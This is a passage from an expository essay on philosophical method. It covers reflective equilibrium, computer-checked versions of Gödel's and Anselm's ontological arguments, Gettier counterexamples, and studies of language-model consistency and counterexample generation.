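The signatories did not say the conclusion is true, and some of them reject others' reasons for signing. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion because people cannot picture enormous numbers and may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Some read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the conclusion. Others think the phrase "a life worth living" may have no clear meaning outside a particular context, or that such vast populations will never be a practical option. The statement also quotes a late paper in which Parfit called his earlier reasoning a "mistake" because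 one cannot reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible.

This is a real change in how a group of experts treats an inconsistency, though they chose to sign and nobody surveyed the field. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion resolves Parfit's paradox, but it doesn't by itself avoid Arrhenius's theorem, because the theorem doesn't assume that the conclusion is false. Total utilitarians, who rank populations by their total welfare, avoid the theorem by rejecting Weak Quality Addition. They then have to accept that any amount of torment is worth adding if enough lives barely worth living are added with it.

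### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers who find an inconsistency need a way to decide what to give up. Many appeal to *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person seeks by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes David Lewis, who thought that intuitions and theories are both just opinions and that "a reasonable goal for a philosopher is to bring them into equilibrium". For example, someone who believes in saving as many lives as possible, but also thinks it wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others, might qualify the principle or change their mind about pushing him.

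Critics complain that this description is too vague to rule anything out. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answered by writing the method down as a procedure that a computer can follow. A simulated thinker starts with a set of commitments, which are sentences it accepts. It picks the theory that scores best given those commitments, then picks the commitments that score best given that theory, and so on until nothing changes. The score is a weighted sum of three things:

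- how closely the theory's implications match the commitments, with a weight of 0.35 in their main examples
- how much the theory implies with how few principles (0.55)
- how many of the original commitments survive (0.1)

The examples use seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. A thinker who starts with 3, 4 and 5 adopts sentence 1 as its theory. A thinker who starts with 2, 3, 4 and 5 has contradictory commitments, since 2 rules out 4, so it drops 2 and reaches the same end state as the first. But a thinker who starts with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 has equally good reasons to build its theory on 1 or on 2. It has two best end states, which contradict each other, and a random choice along the way determines which one it reaches.

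Beisbart and colleagues proved that the procedure always stops and never lowers the score. In 500 runs from random starting points, 95% ended in a state with the highest score available from that starting point, and when they varied the weights instead, 88% did. Because the score depends partly on where each thinker began, these figures measure how well each one does by its own standard, not whether thinkers agree.

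Later simulations tested whether seeking reflective equilibrium leads people to agree. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that the formal model increases agreement but does not lead everyone to a single end state. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model that guarantees every individual reaches equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. These results are compatible, since thinkers can move closer together and still hold many different positions. Real philosophers also read one another and discover new arguments, so the simulations cannot predict how far they will agree. But the results do give reason to doubt that making one's views coherent is enough to bring everyone to the same answer.

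### When inconsistency is reasonable

So far an inconsistency has counted as a sign that something needs to change, but the preface paradox may be an exception. An author writes a book containing 200 claims, checks each carefully, and is 99% confident of every one. In the preface, the author admits that the book surely contains a mistake. This is sensible, because if errors are independent, the chance that all 200 claims are true is only about 13%. But the 200 claims and the admission cannot all be true, so a reasonable author knowingly holds inconsistent beliefs.

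A common reply is that the author's degrees of confidence are coherent. Because the 201 claims cannot all be true, their probabilities must add up to no more than 200, and the author's add up to a little under 199. The problem comes from treating "99% confident" as plain belief and then requiring plain beliefs to be consistent.

Some accounts of reflective equilibrium do make that demand. According to *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024), the claims a person in equilibrium accepts must be consistent with each other, and the person must be prepared to accept whatever follows from them. The author of the book would then have to accept that it contains no errors, or stop accepting some of its claims. A defender of such an account can say that accepting a claim takes more than finding it very probable. Either way, an inconsistency among hundreds of claims is a much weaker reason to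 criticise a philosopher than one among the three or four claims at the centre of a theory.

Philosophers also disagree about logic, and so about what a contradiction rules out. In standard, or classical, logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose that it is raining and also not raining. Since it is raining, either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. Some logicians reject the last step. Some of them also think that a few contradictions are true. Their usual example is the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. In surveys, philosophers favour classical logic, but not overwhelmingly.

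This matters less in practice than it might, because hardly anyone who accepts a true contradiction about that sentence would accept that Meagre is both worse than Modest and at least as good as it. But validity checks cannot settle a dispute about the rules for checking validity. The probability limits are not neutral in that dispute, since the usual definition of probability relies on classical logic. The model of Beisbart and colleagues sets the question aside by fixing in advance which sentences imply which.

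### Consistent and wrong

The most familiar objection to relying on consistency is that a false story can be consistent. A careful novelist can describe a whole country without contradiction, and a conspiracy theorist can adjust beliefs until none conflict. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, reply that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Defenders commonly add that the judgments a person starts with have some credibility of their own, or that the result must also fit background theories from outside the topic. The novelist's sentences have no such credibility, because the novelist made them up. This is a fair answer for fiction, but it helps less when two people start from opposite moral judgments that each finds obvious, because the method then has to treat both starting points as credible.

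Language models are convenient for studying how often consistency and truth go together, because researchers can ask them the same question in many forms and, where an answer is known, count the mistakes.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested forecasts without needing to know the outcomes. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 60% chance that it won't. Those forecasts imply that 60 cents is a fair price for each of two tickets, one paying a dollar if the price rises and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns a dollar, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about events constructed from stock returns and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting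 against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

More capable models seem to do better on at least some consistency tests. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined conflicts such as calling an event 60% likely but turning down a bet on it at two-to-one odds, and found them much less common in the most capable models.

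High accuracy does not guarantee consistency, though. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded logic questions in ways that should not affect the reasoning, such as by adding a double negation. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy and 86.6% consistency. When two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, so the check exposed errors that the accuracy score did not reflect.

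The evidence is mixed on whether more consistent models are also more accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how often models kept the same answer when a question was paraphrased. This consistency had a correlation with accuracy of 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, so the more consistent small models tended to be wrong more often.

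Consistency is also a less reliable sign of correctness on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran AI agents on the same tasks repeatedly. They were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they took nearly the same steps in every run, and 41–65% of the time where their steps varied a lot. But on hard tasks, graders marked the agent wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where it behaved the same way each time. Some of those marks reflected problems with the grading, but in about 70% of the 52 the agent had committed to a wrong answer.

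A misleading premise can produce the same effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam, and 37 of 38 models became less accurate. Models without a reasoning mode gave the same wrong answer more consistently, while the answers of models that reasoned by default varied slightly more. A consistency check would have caught some of that variation but passed the repeated mistake. This is worrying for philosophy, where everybody may share the misleading assumption.

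Training for consistency has produced modest gains. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) trained a small Llama 2 model to give matching answers to paraphrased questions, and human graders found its answers more accurate than the original model's. But a model trained without the paper's method reached comparable accuracy, so the improvement probably came from extra training in general. The paper's method did produce more pairs of answers that were both correct and matching.

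*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using limited Dutch books as a training objective, which would penalize a model for forecasts that someone could exploit. This could remove many errors without anyone having to know the right answers. But a model trained only to avoid guaranteed losses could succeed by describing a single fictional world with complete certainty, because its forecasts would be perfectly consistent.

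## Philosophical arguments checked by computer

In the seventeenth century Leibniz hoped for a formal language in which philosophers could settle disputes by saying "Let us calculate". Benzmüller (2017), in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, notes that logicians have instead developed a large and growing collection of different logics. Anyone who wants a computer to check an argument has to choose one of them. The whole procedure has four steps:

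1. Write down the premises, the definitions and the conclusion.
2. Choose a logic that can express them. An argument about what must be the case needs a *modal* logic, which has rules for "necessarily" and "possibly".
3. Encode the argument in a proof assistant such as Isabelle.
4. Search for a proof of the conclusion, for a contradiction among the premises, and for a *countermodel*, which is an imaginary arrangement of things that makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

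Isabelle's usual logic has no symbol for "necessarily", so researchers build one out of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. They turn each sentence into a function that gives "true" or "false" for each world. "Necessarily p" is true at a world if p is true at every world *accessible* from it, meaning every world that counts as possible from there. Different assumptions about accessibility give different modal logics. K, the weakest of the standard ones, makes no assumptions. KB assumes symmetry, which means that if world A is accessible from world B, B is also accessible from A. S5, which philosophers often use, also assumes that every world is accessible from itself and that any world accessible in two steps is accessible in one.

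A proof shows that the argument is valid, and a countermodel shows that it isn't. If the search finds neither, the question stays open.

### The contradiction in Gödel's axioms

The most thoroughly checked argument in philosophy is the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, recount that Gödel showed a short sketch of it in confidence to Dana Scott, a fellow logician, in spring 1970. Scott mentioned a slightly altered version in a Princeton seminar, and word spread quickly.

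The argument has one undefined term, "positive", which applies to properties. Gödel's 1970 manuscript uses it to define three others:

- A being is *God-like* if it has every positive property.
- A property is an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

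Scott's version has five axioms:

1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

Gödel's manuscript has much the same axioms, except that it derives the third from a principle about combining positive properties.

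Axioms 1 and 2 imply that every positive property is one that something could have. If nothing could have a particular positive property, that property would necessarily imply every other property, since there could be no exceptions. It would then imply its own negation, which would be positive by axiom 2, but axiom 1 forbids a property and its negation from both being positive.

Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so that property necessarily implies every property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. Necessary existence is positive, so something could have it. But then each of that thing's essences would have to belong to something, so something would have to be different from itself. The axioms therefore contradict each other.

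The derivation of the inconsistency in Gödel's ontological argument is short, but commentators missed it for about forty years. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that the theorem prover LEO-II detected it automatically in 2013, and that they then needed a lot of time to understand the prover's refutation and rebuild it in Isabelle.

Scott's version avoids the contradiction because it adds a clause to the definition of essence, requiring that a thing have any property that is its essence. Nothing is different from itself, so self-difference cannot be anything's essence. Benzmüller (2022) writes in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* that Scott added the clause because it seemed natural, without knowing that it removed a contradiction. Gödel had included it in some earlier notes, so leaving it out in 1970 was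 probably an oversight. Restoring the clause corrects the error and leaves most of Gödel's argument intact.

### Modal collapse

In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013), Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used a program to confirm that Scott's axioms are consistent, and automated provers to derive each theorem.

1. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.
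2. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Suppose a God-like being is wise. Then wisdom is positive, because otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would have that too. By axiom 4, wisdom is also positive at every accessible world, so every God-like being there is wise. The same reasoning applies to any other property.
3. A God-like being has necessary existence, so if there is a God-like being at one world, there is one at every world accessible from it.
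4. There is a God-like being at some world accessible from ours. If accessibility is symmetric, our world is accessible from that one, so there is one here too, and therefore at every world accessible from here.

The formalization showed that symmetry is the only assumption about accessibility the proof needs, so the logic KB is enough. To dismiss the argument, a critic who finds S5 too strong still has to object to KB or to an axiom.

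Unfortunately, the same axioms imply *modal collapse*, which means that whatever is true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining. Being God-like is its essence, so this property belongs to every God-like being at every accessible world. There is a God-like being at each of those worlds, so it is raining at all of them, and the same argument works for any other truth.

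The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel noticed in 1987, without a computer, that Scott's axioms for Gödel's ontological argument imply that every truth is necessary. Some scholars think Gödel may have intended this result. But most people believe that a rainy day could have been dry, so they have to reject at least one of the axioms, or the logic.

### Repairing the argument

C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting had each proposed a version without modal collapse. Anderson weakened axiom 1, so that a property and its negation can both fail to be positive, and adjusted the definitions to match. Fitting applied "positive" to the set of things that fall under a concept, rather than to the concept itself as Scott had. Being the tallest person in the room and being the oldest are different concepts, but if one person is both, the two concepts have the same set. *Computer-Supported Analysis of Positive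 Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) verified that both versions avoid the collapse and found that they are closely related mathematically, although they look quite different.

Benzmüller's simplified variant came out of experiments in removing parts of Scott's theory and checking what still followed. It does without essence and necessary existence and has three axioms:

- Being different from oneself is not positive.
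- If everything with some positive property also has a second property, the second property is positive.
- Being God-like is positive.

If nothing is God-like, then everything God-like is trivially different from itself, so self-difference is positive, which contradicts the first of these axioms. So a God-like being exists, and since the axioms hold at every world, one exists at every world. The proof works even in the modal logic K. Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, found a two-world model in which the axioms hold and modal collapse fails.

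The axiom about pairs of properties is much stronger than Scott's axiom 2, because it drops the word "necessarily". If wisdom is positive and all wise beings happen to own hats, then owning a hat is positive. Benzmüller found the axiom among the consequences of Scott's theory, where it follows from axiom 1 and the existence of a God-like being. Such a being is wise, so it owns a hat, and all its properties are positive. But someone who doesn't believe in God cannot use this as a reason to accept the axiom. The simplified argument is easier to follow than Scott's, but probably less persuasive to anyone undecided. Benzmüller leaves the question of its persuasiveness to philosophy and theology.

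The 2025 notes formalize Gödel's own manuscript as closely as possible. They include a new way to remove the contradiction, which keeps Gödel's definition of essence but no longer counts the empty property as implying other properties. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, translated all thirty files behind the notes into Lean and used them to test automated provers. With up to a minute per problem, the provers together proved 232 of the 294 valid steps (79%) and, correctly, none of the 35 statements refuted in the notes.

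Provers and model finders can both fail on a claim whose countermodels are all infinite. Gödel's axiom about combining positive properties covers two at a time, and a footnote extends it to any number. Without the footnote, provers could not derive even the possibility of a God-like being, and Nitpick found no countermodel. In *Demodalising Gödel's God*, Benzmüller (2026) describes an infinite countermodel, which Nitpick missed because it searches only finite ones. Its individuals are the natural numbers, and its positive properties include being greater than 1, being greater than 2, and so on. For any two positive properties, some number has both, but no number has them all, so none is God-like.

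That paper is mainly a reply to Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes, who had argued that any argument of this kind leads to modal collapse. In Scott's theory the positive properties form an *ultrafilter*, which means that the collection contains exactly one of each property and its negation, excludes the empty property, and includes any property obtained by combining two members or weakening one. Odifreddi and Gomes held that the collapse follows whenever the positive properties have this structure and are exactly the properties shared by all God-like beings.

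Benzmüller answered with a model small enough to check by hand. It has one individual and two worlds, each accessible from itself and the other. At each world, the positive properties are exactly those the individual has there, so the individual is God-like at both. But it can rain at one world and not at the other, so modal collapse fails.

Axiom 4 also fails in this model, because the property of being such that it is raining is positive only in worlds where it rains. Benzmüller proved that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter at every world, modal collapse holds exactly when axiom 4 does. Isabelle's trusted core checked 125 of the paper's 170 formal statements, including this proof and the two-world model. The other 45 depend on Nitpick's output.

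| Version | Main change from Scott's | Modal collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | none | yes |
| Anderson | a property and its negation can both fail to be positive | no |
| Fitting | "positive" applies to sets of things | no |
| Simplified variant | three axioms, without essence or necessary existence | no |
| Ultrafilter variant | positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world, and axiom 4 is dropped | no |

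All five versions imply that a God-like being necessarily exists. The dispute about ultrafilters is not quite over, because Benzmüller grants that Odifreddi and Gomes are right about Gödel's "positive" if "the ultrafilter" means a single collection that is the same at every world, a reading that includes axiom 4. A theorem prover cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is about what belongs to the ultrafilter structure.

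### A paradox in object theory

The philosopher Edward Zalta's *object theory* is an axiomatic theory of abstract objects, such as numbers and fictional characters. It distinguishes two ways of having a property. Sherlock Holmes *encodes* being a detective, because the stories describe him as one, but only a real detective *exemplifies* it. For any collection of properties, the theory provides an abstract object that encodes exactly those properties.

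This leads to a contradiction if there is a property K that an object exemplifies exactly when it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify. If the object that encodes only K exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify. That property can only be K, so the object doesn't exemplify K. But if it doesn't exemplify K, then it encodes a property it doesn't exemplify, so it does exemplify K. Zalta knew of this paradox and blocked it by restricting which conditions define a property.

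While encoding the theory in Isabelle, Daniel Kirchner found a loophole in the restriction. One could put the forbidden condition inside a description ("the thing that is such and such") and bring the paradox back by using that description to define a property. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, say that work on the encoding led to changes in the theory. They also say that a first-order prover, Prover9, had earlier exposed an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a paper had left as an exercise.

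The object-theory result is stronger evidence against Zalta's theory than LEO-II's result was against Gödel. Zalta had already stated his theory in a formal language, so a defender could not easily reply that the computer had checked the wrong theory. There was also no independently motivated clause that could be added to repair it.

### Anselm's argument with one premise

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, as the greatest thing anyone can conceive, must exist, because otherwise one could conceive of something greater, namely a thing that does exist. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed this with three premises:

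- There is something conceivable than which nothing greater can be conceived.
- Of any two different conceivable things, one is greater than the other.
- If the conceivable thing than which nothing greater can be conceived doesn't exist, then something greater than it can be conceived.

The argument's logic allows for conceivable things that don't exist, so the first premise doesn't simply assert that God exists. Prover9 derived the conclusion from the last premise alone.

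To see how, suppose that God, defined as the conceivable thing than which nothing greater can be conceived, doesn't exist. By the premise, something conceivable is greater than God. In Oppenheimer and Zalta's logic, a statement of this form can be true only if "God" refers to something. So there is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater can be conceived, but something greater can be conceived. This is a contradiction, so God exists.

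One objection is that the reduction doesn't remove any important assumptions. In the original argument, two premises established that there is exactly one greatest conceivable thing. In the short version, this follows from the remaining premise and the rule about reference once one supposes that God doesn't exist. An atheist who doubts that the description refers to anything therefore has a reason to reject the remaining premise. The computer scientist John Rushby, who has checked several formal versions of Anselm's argument, argues that each of them begs the question in some way.

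Gaunilo, a contemporary of Anselm, raised a different objection, which Rushby summarizes in *Computational Metaphysics* as the existence of a perfect island. If we replace "thing" with "island" throughout, the same steps show that the greatest conceivable island exists. Prover9 would accept this argument too. A defender of Anselm has to explain why the premise is plausible for God but not for islands. The short version at least shows that this is the premise to argue about.

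### One text, several formulas

A proof certifies only the formula given to the computer, and several formulas often seem to fit the same text. Gödel's footnote about combining "any number" of positive properties is an example. The 2025 notes left three questions open, mostly about what follows in S4, a modal logic without symmetry. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, settled all three, but noticed that the formula for the footnote also covers a collection containing no properties. Gödel probably wasn't thinking of that case, but including it made the answers follow even in the weaker logic K, which Benzmüller considered too easy to be convincing. Requiring at least two different properties gave the same answers, although one version of the argument then needed a further adjustment.

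An encoding can also express more than the original logic. Because Isabelle treats worlds as objects, a prover can use a property such as "being at world 7", which Gödel's modal language cannot express. A proof that uses such a property is valid in the encoding but may not correspond to any argument in Gödel's logic. Benzmüller wrote a program to look for these properties and found that every result in the 2025 notes has a proof without them. Kirchner and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in object theory by adding a layer that allows only the theory's own axioms and rules.

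These problems came up even though Gödel's manuscript was already close to a formal language. A translator of ordinary philosophical prose has to decide much more, including whether a word has the same meaning throughout and which unstated premises the author relied on.

### Translation by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of formalization, but in 2026 tests they often changed or missed the meaning. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) turned a logic textbook into Lean code and tested 17 models on parts of it. The best scored only 20.3% on formalization. The test compares each answer with a reference version, so it may reject some faithful translations, but it specifies the names and general form of the answer to limit this.

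The team had used AI agents to write the reference code, and experts still spent about six person-months correcting it. In one case an agent left two conditions out of a rule for proving that something holds of everything. One condition requires the proof to start from an arbitrary individual. Without it, someone could assume that Socrates is Greek and infer that everyone is. Lean accepted the faulty definition because it was a valid definition of a different rule. Agents noticed a problem only when they repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, and even then they could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong.

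Other errors come from the formal language itself. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts translation errors into 28 kinds, including some in which the code looks right to a mathematician. For instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

Models often miss defects when they check a translation somebody else has made. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to match phrases in mathematical texts with pieces of Lean code and mark the mismatches. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8% on a measure that rewards finding real defects and penalizes false alarms. It found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty translations, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Human experts miss defects too. One faulty translation in the test had been the official answer in an earlier collection, although it covered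 only complex numbers and the textbook meant real numbers as well.

These figures concern mathematics and logic, so they don't measure how faithfully models translate philosophical prose, but one part of the test by Feng, Mao and colleagues may still be relevant to it. They removed the surrounding text from some items, which left the statements ambiguous, so nobody could say whether the translations were faithful. The best model recognized only 28.2% of these cases, and models often gave a definite verdict anyway. Mathematicians can usually resolve such ambiguity by looking up an earlier definition, but philosophers often disagree about what a text means even after reading all of it.

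Benzmüller has used AI in his work on Gödel's argument, including Claude to help prepare the August 2026 paper and its Isabelle files. Gödel's argument is a much easier starting point for a model than a chapter of Kant, because logicians had already spent decades settling what the formulas should be.

### Reasons to accept the premises

Scott's five axioms are consistent, because they are all true in a model with a single world that contains one pebble, where a property counts as positive if the pebble has it. The pebble is God-like in this model because it has every positive property, and it has necessary existence because there are no other worlds where it could be missing. The axioms can therefore be true without a God in the religious sense. To get from the formal conclusion to a religious one, a person needs reasons to think that the axioms are still true when "positive" means something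 like "good" or "perfect".

The formalizations don't supply those reasons, and some of the axioms look doubtful on that reading. Under Axiom 1, either being left-handed or not being left-handed must be positive, but neither seems to be a perfection. In 2013 Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote that the critical discussion of the concepts and axioms "remains a human responsibility".

Computer checks have given people more reason to reject premises than to accept them. The contradiction LEO-II found showed that a set of axioms could not all be true, and Kirchner's paradox forced a change in a theory its author had been developing for decades. Modal collapse counts against Scott's axioms for anyone who thinks some things could have been otherwise.

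Reducing the number of premises can in principle strengthen the support for a conclusion. If someone is 90% confident of each of Oppenheimer and Zalta's three premises, the uncertainties add up to 30%, so the argument guarantees only that God's existence is at least 70% probable. With one premise, the guarantee rises to 90%. But few people are likely to stay 90% confident of that premise once they see that it implies God's existence by itself. Someone who was 10% confident that God exists, and who accepts the logic, can be at most 10% confident of the premise unless the proof makes them more confident that God exists.

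## Testing theories by counterexample

Most philosophers never put an argument into a formal language. They usually test a general claim by looking for a case where it fails. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice consists in paying one's debts, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and demands it back after going mad. Returning it would pay the debt but would not be just. Socrates could see that the definition was wrong without having a better one, which is why counterexamples are so useful in a subject with few known answers.

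### Gettier's case

The best-known counterexample in modern philosophy concerns knowledge. By the middle of the twentieth century several philosophers had proposed definitions with much the same structure. A person knows something if and only if:

- it is true
- the person believes it
- the person is justified in believing it

They intended these conditions to be *necessary*, so that nobody has knowledge without meeting all three, and *sufficient*, so that anybody who meets all three has knowledge. Gettier (1963) argued that they are not sufficient in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*

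Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he has never counted them.

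In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is in fact driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith again has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge.

Smith reasons from something false in both cases, so one natural repair is to add a fourth condition, that the person did not infer the belief from anything false. Philosophers soon found a counterexample to that too. In a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a man called Henry drives through a district where, unknown to him, nearly all the apparent barns are painted fronts. He happens to look at the only real one and believes it is a barn. He sees it clearly and doesn't seem to infer anything from a falsehood, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, since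 he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. A defender of the repair can say that Henry does know, or that he tacitly relied on the false assumption that things that look like barns around there are barns. Someone who accepts the counterexample might add a condition about how easily the person could have been wrong, and critics then look for a counterexample to the new condition.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) agree that Gettier refuted the old definition. None of the many proposed replacements has won similar acceptance.

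### What a counterexample needs

A case refutes a general theory if it meets three requirements:

1. The case is possible.
2. The theory implies a verdict on it.
3. That verdict is wrong.

Smith never existed, but a definition of knowledge has to fit every possible case, so an invented case can refute it. *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that there is no theoretical reason to require even that a counterexample be possible. This is hard to accept for a theory that only makes a claim about all possible cases, because an impossible case cannot conflict with it. It is more plausible for theories about what *makes* something so. Critics of the view that acts are wrong because God forbids them often ask whether cruelty would be right if God commanded it. Many believers answer that God could not command it, but the question still seems to bear on whether God's commands make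 acts right or wrong.

A theory often implies a verdict only with the help of other assumptions. Gettier stated two, that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who deduces a belief from a justified one is justified in believing that too. Someone who rejects the second assumption can say that Smith was never justified in his belief about the coins, so the old definition correctly implies that he lacks knowledge. Few philosophers have wanted to defend the definition this way, because it would mean that people can lose their justification by reasoning correctly.

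The requirement that the verdict be wrong is the hardest to check. Anyone can confirm the counterexample to Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem by working out that zero plus zero is zero, but no calculation can settle whether Smith knows. Moti Mizrahi therefore argues that a counterexample never refutes a philosophical theory by itself. It shows only that either the theory or some further assumption is false, and the crucial assumption is that people's judgments about imaginary cases are a good guide to the truth.

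When philosophers test theories by counterexample, they may reject a true one because they misjudge a case, or keep a false one because nobody has thought of the right case or everybody misjudges it.

### Language models and counterexamples

Graduate students in philosophy sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it with ten nouns, such as "friend", and ten verbs, such as "lie". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each, for example "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model described a realistic case that the definition would get wrong, another revised the definition to handle it, and so on. The instructions forbade repairs that changed the subject, made the definition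 trivial or merely listed exceptions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random in the longer chains, which ran for 50 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 took every turn in the shorter chains, which ran for ten. Altogether the models completed 7,200 rounds. Opus 4.5 also judged whether counterexamples were genuine.

To see how far they could trust this judge, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus chains, without being told which round each came from. On average the five raters accepted 32% as genuine, while Opus accepted 60%. According to the published figures, the 300 comparisons between a rater's verdict and Opus's (five raters for each of 60 counterexamples) break down as follows.

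| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepted** | 84 | 12 |
| **Person rejected** | 96 | 108 |

In 96 of the 108 disagreements, Opus accepted a counterexample that a person had rejected. If the people were right, Opus had a false acceptance rate of 47% (96 of 204) and a false rejection rate of 12.5% (12 of 96). A developer who rewarded a model for every counterexample Opus accepted would reward many bad ones.

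The human ratings were not a very reliable standard, however. Pairs of raters agreed on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples, with an average of 68%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this and is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of people, and between 0.23 and 0.46 for Opus and a person. Opus thus agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other, although it was much more lenient.

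Some cases were easy. One chain started with the definition that a game is an activity done for fun, and everyone, including Opus, accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Everyone rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbours are two miles away as a counterexample to the idea that neighbours live close to each other, since two miles can be close in the country. Opus thought that children's make-believe was a game without fixed rules, and cited psychologists and game theorists in support, but four of the five people said it wasn't a game. The people also disagreed among themselves about whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is accusing the child of doing something wrong.

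Longer play did not help. Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings of conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48% to 9%, and people, who are stricter than Opus, would probably have accepted even fewer. Models shown the whole history of a chain did no better than models shown only the latest definition.

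Genuine counterexamples seem to have become rarer because the models ran out of good objections. Their instructions required them to keep objecting, so they produced bad ones. If the counterexamples had become rarer because the definitions were getting better and harder to refute, we would expect the accuracy ratings to have kept rising. Even by Opus's lenient count, about four in five objections in the 50-round chains were bad. Revising a definition to answer a bad objection corrects nothing and usually makes the definition longer.

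In the chains for "expert", a requirement to understand principles, rather than merely have knowledge, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain, while nearly every definition of "forgive" kept the requirement to give up resentment. The proportion of genuine counterexamples ranged from 12% for "mistake" to 55% for "neighbour", and independent chains for the same concept gave similar figures. Some concepts therefore seem harder to define than others, at least for this model.

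Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game, so the experiment doesn't show whether philosophers would improve a definition in fifty quick rounds. They think philosophers have produced better analyses and better counterexamples over decades, for instance in work on causation. Stronger models than these four have also appeared since. The experiment does show that repeated objection and repair doesn't guarantee progress if whoever runs the process can't reliably tell a good objection from a bad one.

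### Keeping the theory

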